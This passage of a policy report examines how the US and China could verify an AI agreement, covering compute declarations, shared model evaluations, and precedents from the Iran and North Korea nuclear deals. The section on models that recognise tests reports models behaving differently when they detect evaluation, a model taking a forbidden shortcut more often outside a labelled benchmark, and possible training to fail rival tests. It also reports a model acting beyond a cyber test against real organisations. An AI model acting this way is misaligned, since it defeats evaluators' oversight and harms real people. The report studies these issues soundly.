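*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to a US–China agreement under which both countries declare large training runs. It begins with the failed 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, in which Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than figures produced by seismologists.

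Data centres, like missile silos, are big and fairly easy to find, but a single cluster may serve online shopping, scientific research and intelligence work. An inspector who checked the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country could mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did military work. A complete list of sites would also show an adversary where to bomb or sabotage.

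The danger of declaring computing power depends on what the rival already knows. Epoch AI publishes the locations of many large American data centres, so Washington would reveal little by declaring them, and would therefore show little good faith. It would risk much more by declaring a secret military cluster. A government that intended to cooperate might still refuse to do that because it feared an attack, so a refusal would be weak evidence of a plan to cheat.

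One reply is to limit what inspectors can learn. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to check that the Soviet Union was not hiding SS-20s inside the canisters of a permitted missile, the SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the pattern of neutrons outside the canister, without opening it. Inspectors under an AI agreement could similarly count chips and read serial numbers without seeing any code, or let a device that both sides trust examine the network traffic and report only whether it matched the declaration.

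Another reply is to use cryptography, as Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten have proposed for nuclear sites in North Korea. A government would list all its sites at the start but hand over only a coded fingerprint of each entry, from which nobody could work out the location. It would reveal the entries a few at a time as the agreement progressed. Since any change to an entry would change its fingerprint, the government could not rewrite the list later, and a site that matched no fingerprint must have been left off the original list. This suits a phased agreement well because the government commits to a full list in the first phase but reveals its sites gradually.

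Daley welcomes such methods but doubts that they will solve the problem. Researchers have shown how to limit leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which is much easier than protecting a whole inspection system from a hostile state. An analyst who combined even simple reports on chip use with power data and hiring records might learn how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government must also worry about what future AI systems could infer from data that its rival stores today. It may therefore restrict access further, which leaves more doubt and gives the agreement's opponents at home a reason to demand stricter inspections.

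### Declaring less and less about capability

Even if all these checks worked and a government declared every chip honestly, its rival would still have to work out what those chips could do. That became harder on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. He also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

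Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older finding that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly fall at about sixfold, and MIRI's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 puts it at 16- to 60-fold. The table starts with a capability that now takes 100,000 H100s one month to produce, and shows how many a developer would need to produce it later.

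| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100s needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| 6 times | 17,000 | 2,800 |
| 16 times | 6,300 | 390 |
| 60 times | 1,700 | 28 |

At the sixfold rate, the necessary site shrinks in about 15 months to fewer than 10,000 chips, too small for satellites to detect reliably. Some proposals therefore set very low thresholds. For example, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require monitoring above 16 H100s.

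Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. With the lower threshold, inspectors would cover more of the training runs that matter, but they would also have to look for sites a tenth of the size.

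Compute still matters. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, not all, so the strongest may well have taken more compute. Vladimir Nesov makes this point in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) and guesses that one Claude model used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers also use huge amounts of compute for experiments that aren't counted in the total for a finished model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

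In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. With the same labour, ten times the compute would make progress about 2.8 times as fast. If this is roughly right, a country's total stock of chips is a better guide to its prospects than a list of its largest training runs. Governments could also declare how much compute their companies devote to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish this figure.

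Better algorithms also make an honest declaration weaker evidence of good faith. An exploitative government that expected to win with small training runs could declare every chip, obey a limit on large runs and keep racing.

### Reading a late, incomplete or false declaration

A late declaration is weak evidence of bad faith by itself. Neither government is likely to have a complete register of its country's AI chips, so officials would have to collect the figures from companies that might be slow or uncooperative. The timing of a correction is more informative. If Beijing reported a forgotten site before anyone else had noticed it, Washington could reasonably believe the omission was a mistake. Washington would have much more reason to suspect concealment if the correction came a week after American officials had asked about the site.

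Omissions are harder to interpret. Some Chinese companies have obtained Nvidia chips in breach of American export controls, and an honest list would expose them and their suppliers. Even if Beijing had no plan to break a limit on AI, it might leave those chips out to protect the companies, or because it didn't know about them. The parties could remove this excuse by agreeing not to punish anyone on the basis of the declaration, though Washington would find that hard to accept. An omission is more worrying if the missing chips are the newest ones, are in one place and have enough power and cooling for a large training run.

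Forging serial numbers or disguising a data centre as a steelworks must be deliberate, but by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, even a cooperative government might hide a military cluster because it fears an attack. Suppose trust, the probability that a government is cooperative, is 0.20, and that 30% of cooperative governments and 60% of exploitative ones would hide such a cluster (invented figures). Discovering one would lower trust only to about 0.11.

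The agreement could make hiding a site stronger evidence of bad faith by giving governments a legal way to keep some information secret. For example, it might let each government declare the number of chips at two sensitive sites without giving the sites' locations. Few cooperative governments would then have a reason to lie. If 3% of cooperative governments and 50% of exploitative ones still hid a site, discovering one would lower trust in the government responsible from 0.20 to about 0.015.

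## Sharing evaluations as a first step

Evaluations directly measure what an AI model can do, which a rival could only guess from a declaration of computing power, even a complete one. To evaluate a dangerous capability, testers give the model tasks that it could complete only if it had the capability, and count how often it succeeds.

One such test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines, on which the model attempts a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another, ExploitBench, gives the model 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards turning each into a working attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran both tests on a Chinese model for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

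A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or bad instructions. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the skill of drawing out a model's full ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that current tests generally cannot rule out a dangerous capability. It cites a model that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after the model's release.

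### Four things a government could share

A government could share its testing methods, its results, its test questions or access to the model itself. The table ranks these four options from 1 (most) to 4 (least) for a receiver that mainly wants to learn about the giver's models. The rankings are rough judgements.

| What the giver shares | Usefulness to the receiver | Risk to the giver | Ease of checking |
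|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | 1: the receiver can run any test it likes | 1: the receiver may copy or misuse the model's abilities | 1: the receiver sees the model's answers itself |
| Results | 2: they show what a rival's model can do | 3: they reveal strengths and weaknesses | 4: almost impossible without access |
| Test questions | 3: the receiver can repeat the same test | 2: some contain dangerous knowledge, and leaks ruin them | 2: the receiver can read and run them |
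| General methods | 4: they mostly help it test its own models | 4: much is already public | 3: it can try them, but not see whether the giver uses them |

Once test questions leak, developers can train a model on the answers, which raises its score even if its general ability has not changed. Testers therefore keep some questions private. AISI and CAISI used both public and private questions to test Kimi K3.

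### When a test helps someone build the capability

A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen needs a marking scheme, and a good marking scheme describes what a workable pathogen looks like. Elicitation has a similar problem. If a new way of instructing a model raises its success rate at cyberattacks from 5% to 50%, it gives testers a better measurement but also helps attackers. A developer could also use an automatic test to train a model by rewarding it each time its attack works.

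*The Singapore Consensus* treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but says that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Sheehan wants exchange without bargaining and would share techniques that add much more safety than capability. Sheehan also suggests that officials discuss broader approaches to testing if the details are too risky to share.

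*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation would speed up dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. It rates evaluations as harder to cooperate on than most other areas, including verification methods and shared safety protocols, partly because tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers can contain secret information. Software that only runs tests, such as AISI's Inspect, is probably less likely to expose secrets.

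They also describe a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent someone from detonating a nuclear weapon without permission. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Officials who test AI models might similarly explain how many attempts they give a model, how they check its answers and what score would lead them to stop a release, while keeping their pathogen questions and best elicitation techniques secret.

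But sharing general methods is weak evidence of good faith. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, already publishes much of its guidance, so Chinese officials can read it. For example, NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what people can do without it.

### Rerunning the other side's tests

To test good faith, each government would have to report something that the other could then measure for itself. The two could proceed as follows:

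1. They choose a model from each country and agree on the questions, the tools and the number of attempts.
2. Each tests its own country's model and hands over its results.
3. Each reruns the other's tests on the other's model.
4. Their experts compare the scores and investigate any large gap.

The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites this Joint Verification Experiment as a case of adversaries developing ways to check each other while still competing over the technology. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. After the experiment they negotiated new verification rules, and the treaty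 came into force in 1990.

Scores from AI tests vary more than most people expect. Kimi K3 completed one test, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts. If China honestly reported a 10% success rate for such a model and the United States reran the test ten times, chance alone would produce three or more successes about 7% of the time, so seeing three would be weak evidence of a false report. Four or more would happen only about 1.3% of the time. A hundred attempts would give a much clearer answer, since an honest 10% rate would lead to 20 or more successes in only about one in 500 such reruns. But each attempt by Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), so long reruns are expensive.

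Even a gap too large to be due to chance may have an innocent cause. Washington might, for example, be better at eliciting the model's capabilities or have given the model more time. The experts would need full records of each attempt to tell a hidden capability from a badly run test.

Outside evaluations provide a partial cross-check of the developer's results for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), announced a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's. AISI and CAISI had measured 24% for GLM-5.2, which is consistent with that claim. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute later evaluated GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to develop attack code had more than doubled.

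So Z.ai's claim seems to have been roughly right. But Z.ai was advertising the model's cybersecurity skills and had an incentive to report a high score, so the claim's accuracy is weak evidence of good faith.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August. A comparison that took the two governments six months would probably cover a model that its developer had already replaced.

### The open-weight asymmetry

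Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' parameters, or weights, as Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission. American testers therefore need no permission to download a leading Chinese model, run it on their own computers and ask it secret questions.

Access to a model's weights can affect which tests evaluators are able to run. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before its weights were due. They could run only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot AI was hosting the model. They did not explain further, but testers who send private questions to a company's server risk revealing them to the company.

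Chinese testers cannot do the same with the strongest American models, because American companies do not release the weights. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that many Chinese researchers use American models through overseas proxies, although the companies officially bar them. But those researchers reach only the public versions, whose safeguards block many dangerous requests. When AISI and CAISI tested closed American models for comparison with Kimi K3, they turned the safeguards off to measure the models' full capabilities.

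This asymmetry makes an equal exchange of results a poor test of good faith. If Beijing reports on a model that Washington can test anyway, even an exploitative Chinese government has little reason to lie, so an accurate report is weak evidence of good faith. If Washington reports on a closed model, it may well be tempted to lie, but Beijing has no way to find out whether it did.

Beijing could make its reports more informative by sharing them with Washington before a developer published the weights. Washington would then rerun the tests after publication. A government that tried to gain a few months by understating its models' abilities would risk exposure. These checks would miss any model that the developer never published, just as inspections of declared data centres miss undeclared ones.

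MacCarthy wrote in July that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and restricting them to approved users. That would reduce the asymmetry by taking away Washington's advantage, and it would give American officials a reason of their own to want mutual access.

### What access would require

To check an American report properly, Chinese testers would need to put their own questions to the model with its safeguards off. They would not need the weights, because the model could stay on American servers while they worked under supervision in a third country. Xiao already proposes holding technical exchanges between American and Chinese experts in third countries and forming a joint technical working group.

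The testers would also want proof that they were testing the real model and not a weaker substitute. Bucknall and colleagues suggest research on verifiable audits, whose reported results outsiders can confirm. For example, a trusted device like the one suggested for data-centre inspections might hold the American model and the Chinese questions and reveal only the score. Engineers would have to make the device secure enough for two hostile intelligence services to accept.

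Washington would find even supervised access hard to grant. MacCarthy and Schonander describe what happened with Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026:

- On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences. That group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese.
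- Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.
- On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology.
- On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to both Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public.
- By mid-July the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

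They quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who calls Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in Washington, and they would keep the subject out of the talks. An American president who offered such access would have to explain why Chinese officials could use a model that most Americans could not.

Allies have no guaranteed access either. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic bypassed the British institute for the first time with that release. Before the United States could promise China access, it would need a way to make its companies provide it.

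Security is also a good reason to hesitate. A Chinese institute could collect a model's answers and use them to train a Chinese model, a practice called distillation. Xiao notes that American officials already argue about whether Chinese companies have done this. Limiting the number of questions would reduce the risk, and a device that revealed only scores would reduce it further.

An accident during testing could also be mistaken for an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5's hacking skills with safeguards off and internet access deliberately allowed. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the testers had been Chinese, American victims might well have thought China was attacking them. AISI no longer gives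 models internet access by default in such tests.

Letting a rival test one's strongest model is so risky that it could be much better evidence of good faith than sharing a report. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of cooperative governments and 10% of exploitative ones would offer this access. An offer would then raise trust from 0.20 to 0.50, while a refusal would lower it only to about 0.14. Most cooperative governments would also refuse, so a phased agreement that began with access would probably fail for reasons unrelated to bad faith. The two sides could start with an older closed model instead. They would learn less about each other's intentions but could practise the procedure.

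### What governments have tested so far

The United States and its allies have practised joint testing since November 2024, when they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members agreed to focus on the science of measuring AI and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

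The first exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, in February 2025, in a group that also included Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The group tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated requests. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and AI graders did not always agree with human graders.

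AISI lists the same nine participants for the third exercise, in July 2025. They tested AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cyberattacks. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Because the methods were so new, the participants focused more on how to test agents than on comparing models.

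These exercises show that governments can run the same tests and learn from differences in the results. But the governments were friendly and tested mostly open-weight models, so they had little reason to deceive each other and didn't face the hardest problems that the United States and China would.

The American government, through CAISI, has also tested Chinese models without Chinese cooperation. In 2025 it found that several DeepSeek models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It later found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

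Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It did not achieve full control of the target on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, which a Chinese safety official would probably find useful to know.

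Governments also use such findings for political advantage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. If each government expects the other to publicise embarrassing scores, both will share only flattering ones. A ban on using shared results publicly, like the one suggested for incident reports, would help.

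Chinese institutions could take part in an exchange of evaluations. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own set of safety tests, ForesightSafety Bench, and helped write the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). That report recommends coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". The Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests for extreme risks, using methods similar to American and British ones, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The same paper found that Chinese companies acknowledged testing for dangerous capabilities as a practice but had not yet adopted it systematically. Beijing might therefore have few company results to share at first, even if it were acting in good faith.

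### Models that recognise a test

Two governments could report honestly, get matching scores and still both be wrong about how a model behaves in ordinary use, because many models now recognise when someone is testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on its pre-release tests of models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

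A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does, so the 96% figure does not mean that 96% of the results were misleading. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audit found awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of its transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

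Two other experiments suggest that a model's behaviour in a test depends on what it thinks the testers want. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took it 34% of the time, but only 7% when told that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring behaviour. This small test used a single task. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI and found that mentioning an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling a model what the evaluation measured changed its results substantially. Surprisingly, the models behaved less safely in the tests than in comparable real use.

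If the two governments did not know whether a test's scores were too high or too low, they could not correct the error by subtracting a few points from every score, and rerunning the test would repeat it. They would need to compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, but few companies would give a foreign government their customers' conversations.

Test awareness also makes a new kind of cheating possible, because a government could have a model trained to fail whenever it recognised the rival's questions. Sharing the questions in advance would make this much easier, so each side should keep some secret and make them resemble ordinary work. Testers with the weights can also look for signs of test awareness inside the model, as Anthropic did in its audit. American testers could try this today on a Chinese open-weight model, but Chinese testers could not do the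 same with Mythos if they had only supervised access to it.

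## Dividing concessions into phases: the Iranian and North Korean nuclear agreements

The first steps considered so far mostly involve information, but a phased agreement eventually requires each side to give up something it values. Negotiators must then decide how much each side concedes at each stage, as they did over the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. Iran completed its early phase, but the main agreement failed after the American government changed. North Korea completed the steps that outsiders could watch, then refused the first one that would have let them see more.

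### The 2013 interim deal with Iran

In November 2013 Iran agreed to a six-month deal, the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran was enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors usually need less than 5%, and weapons about 90%. Iran had reached 20%, which takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

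When the deal took effect on 20 January 2014, Iran had 209.1 kg of 20% uranium gas. According to the Arms Control Association, this was just short of the 240 to 250 kg that would make one weapon after further enrichment. The agreement, reprinted in Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, committed Iran to:

- stop enriching above 5%;
- dilute half of the 20% gas and turn the rest into oxide powder for reactor fuel;
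- make no further advances at its two main enrichment plants or at Arak, an unfinished reactor that could have produced plutonium;
- admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the enrichment plants every day, and give them access to its centrifuge workshops.

In return, the other governments suspended sanctions on Iran's petrochemicals, precious metals and car industry, allowed it to buy spare parts for airliners, and stopped pressing Iran's remaining oil customers to buy less. They also released $4.2 billion of Iran's money held in foreign banks. The American government's summary, reprinted in USIP's *White House* (2014), gives the schedule.

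| Date in 2014 | Payment | Share paid so far | Iranian step tied to the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | $550 million | 13% | |
| 1 March | $450 million | 24% | Half of the required dilution |
| 7 March | $550 million | 37% | |
| 10 April | $550 million | 50% | |
| 15 April | $450 million | 61% | All of the required dilution |
| 14 May | $550 million | 74% | |
| 17 June | $550 million | 87% | |
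| 20 July | $550 million | 100% | All of Iran's commitments |

Every payment also depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was complying with the agreement overall. If Iran had cheated, the other governments could have withheld the remaining payments.

Iran finished the dilution by 14 April, a day before the payment tied to it, as the IAEA's *Status of Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2014) shows. By 20 July it had diluted or converted all 209.1 kg, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* (2014).

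Iran was supposed to turn newly produced low-enriched uranium gas into powder, but it finished the plant it needed for this in May 2014 instead of December 2013. Meanwhile, its stock of the gas grew from about 7,600 kg to 8,475 kg, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Joint Plan of Action* (2014). The increase broke no limit, because the cap applied only at the end of the six months.

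In November 2014 the IAEA reported that Iran was feeding uranium into a new type of centrifuge. Iran thought the deal permitted this as research, and the United States called the wording ambiguous, but Iran stopped the test. By then the parties had extended the deal once, and they soon extended it again, to 30 June 2015. On that date Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium gas was 7,537 kg, according to the IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), about the same as when the deal began.

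Iran was much less forthcoming about its past. The IAEA was separately investigating whether Iran had once worked on a bomb, and reported in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2014) that Iran had not explained either of two outstanding matters. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, argued at the time that Iran was hiding evidence of past weapons work to protect talks it expected to end in its favor. That may be right, but a government that had given up on a bomb might also have hidden its past work for fear of punishment.

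### What each side could take back

The interim deal gave each side a way out, though some concessions were easier to reverse than others.

| Concession | How the giver could reverse it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's dilution of 20% uranium | Enrich it again | About seven months at Iran's 2013 rate, less with more centrifuges |
| Iran's conversion of 20% uranium to oxide | Build a line to turn the powder back into gas | Slowly enough for inspectors to notice |
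| Iran's limit on enrichment | Reconnect the centrifuges | Probably days or weeks |
| Daily inspections | Shut the inspectors out | At once, but they would keep what they had learned |
| Suspended sanctions | Enforce them again | Almost at once in law, more slowly in trade |
| Released money | None after payment | Never |

The concessions hardest to reverse were Iran's giving up its 20% enriched uranium and, on the other side, the cash Iran received. This was a reasonable exchange for a first phase. If the agreement had then collapsed, Iran would have been a few billion dollars richer but further from a bomb than when it began.

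Iran could still pass this test easily. The White House valued the relief at $6 billion to $7 billion, while about $100 billion of Iranian money stayed blocked or restricted. In money alone, the first-phase stake was at most about 0.07. With the payoffs used earlier for Kydd's game, a stake that small separates cooperative from exploitative states only if trust is about 0.034. An Iranian government that planned to cheat later would have had a strong reason to comply for eighteen months to get the $100 billion. Money probably understates the stake, though, because Iran also gave up most of a bomb's worth of 20% enriched uranium.

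### From the 2015 agreement to the war of 2026

The main agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015. This time Iran had to act first. It removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. The IAEA confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016, and the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

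Trump, who had campaigned against the agreement, withdrew the United States from it on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA kept reporting that Iran was within the main limits. He restored all the American sanctions within six months. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in steps roughly two months apart. On 5 January 2020 it announced that it would accept no operational restrictions on its programme but would cooperate with inspectors "as in the past", according to the IAEA (2020). Iran could have reversed these steps and probably hoped to use them in bargaining, but they did not persuade the United States to rejoin the agreement.

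From 2021, Iran restricted inspections and enriched some uranium to 60%. Iran International reported that Iran had about 440 kg of this uranium when inspectors last checked, in June 2025. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month.

The 2015 agreement had a "snapback" mechanism for restoring United Nations sanctions. After a complaint, the sanctions would return within 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so neither Russia nor China could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism, and the sanctions returned in law in late September 2025, but not every government accepted them. At a divided Council meeting in December, Iran's ambassador insisted that the resolution behind them had expired on 18 October, according to UN News (2025).

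The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the fighting and gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final deal. CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026) reported that Iran could export oil as soon as it signed. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), Iran would at minimum have to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them.

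In 2014 inspectors were at work from the first day, but in 2026 the two sides could not agree on when inspections would start. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Iranian deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi replied that Iran would decide on such visits only within a final agreement and after "practical action" to end all sanctions.

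The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal. According to Davenport (2026), in *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran*, both sides had violated the ceasefire and paid little attention to nuclear issues. The United States had already restored sanctions on Iranian oil, as Gulf News' *Trump’s 60-day Iran deadline expires. The war goes on* notes, so it had reversed its main early concession within two months.

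In September Grossi told the IAEA's board that Iran had not given the agency access to the bombed sites or information about them. The Jerusalem Post (2026) also reports Iran's explanation that the agency would pass secrets to the countries that had attacked Iran. Most governments in Iran's position would have the same fear, so its refusal is poor evidence of what it plans to do with the uranium. The board then voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the Security Council, according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026). By November Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

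### Why the early phase could not predict 2018

The interim deal showed that Iran would carry out measurable promises on schedule, that inspectors could check them, and that the two sides could settle an ambiguity without a crisis. All three remained true for the first two years of the main agreement.

No one knows whether Iran would have kept the later limits voluntarily, because the United States left the agreement first. Iran's breaches from 2019 do not settle the question, since in Kydd's game even a cooperative state stops complying once its partner has cheated. Enriching uranium to 60% had little civilian use, but a government could have done it to gain leverage as well as to build a bomb.

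Some evidence against Iran also predates the American withdrawal. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a bomb until the end of 2003. Its board closed the investigation even though Iran's answers were incomplete. Israeli agents seized Iran's nuclear archive in January 2018, and The Jerusalem Post writes that the files proved Iran had been systematically hiding the weapons side of its programme. The files showed that Iran had lied about its past, a subject the early phase had left for later. Because most of them described old work, they did not show that Iran was breaking the 2015 limits.

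The deal also tested the Obama administration's good faith, but not that of later administrations. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators publicly warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Iranian officials could therefore see this risk, but Obama could not reduce it by making payments on time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Iranian officials saw a 90% chance that Obama's government would keep its word, a 50% chance that a Republican would win the next presidential election, and a 40% chance that a Republican president would stay in the agreement. Suppose also that a Democratic successor was certain to stay. The officials would then put the chance of the agreement lasting at 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 63%. If the interim deal had removed every doubt about Obama, that chance would have risen only to 70%, because most of the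 risk came from his successor.

A treaty would have been harder for a successor to abandon, but Obama could not have won the 67 Senate votes he needed to ratify one. Presidents can also abandon ratified treaties, as Trump did with the INF Treaty in 2019. Another way to guard against withdrawal is to delay the concessions that are hardest to reverse. The next American president takes office in January 2029, so a Chinese government worried about a repeat of the 2018 American withdrawal from the Iran agreement could hold back its least reversible concessions on AI until that president has renewed the agreement.

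### North Korea's freeze of 1994

North Korea had already learned that inspectors could detect plutonium separation it had not declared. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Chemical analysis of samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear complex showed that North Korea had separated plutonium in at least three different years. North Korea refused further inspections, and by mid-1994 the United States was considering an air strike.

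In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its small working reactor, its plant for extracting plutonium and the construction of two much larger reactors. The United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and organised an international consortium to build two modern reactors by a target date of 2003. IAEA inspectors lived at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

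The full accounting for past plutonium, the step that would have revealed the most, was scheduled late in the sequence. North Korea did not have to provide it until a large part of the new reactor project was complete, but had to do so before the key nuclear components arrived. Workers did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, so the project never reached the stage at which the accounting was due.

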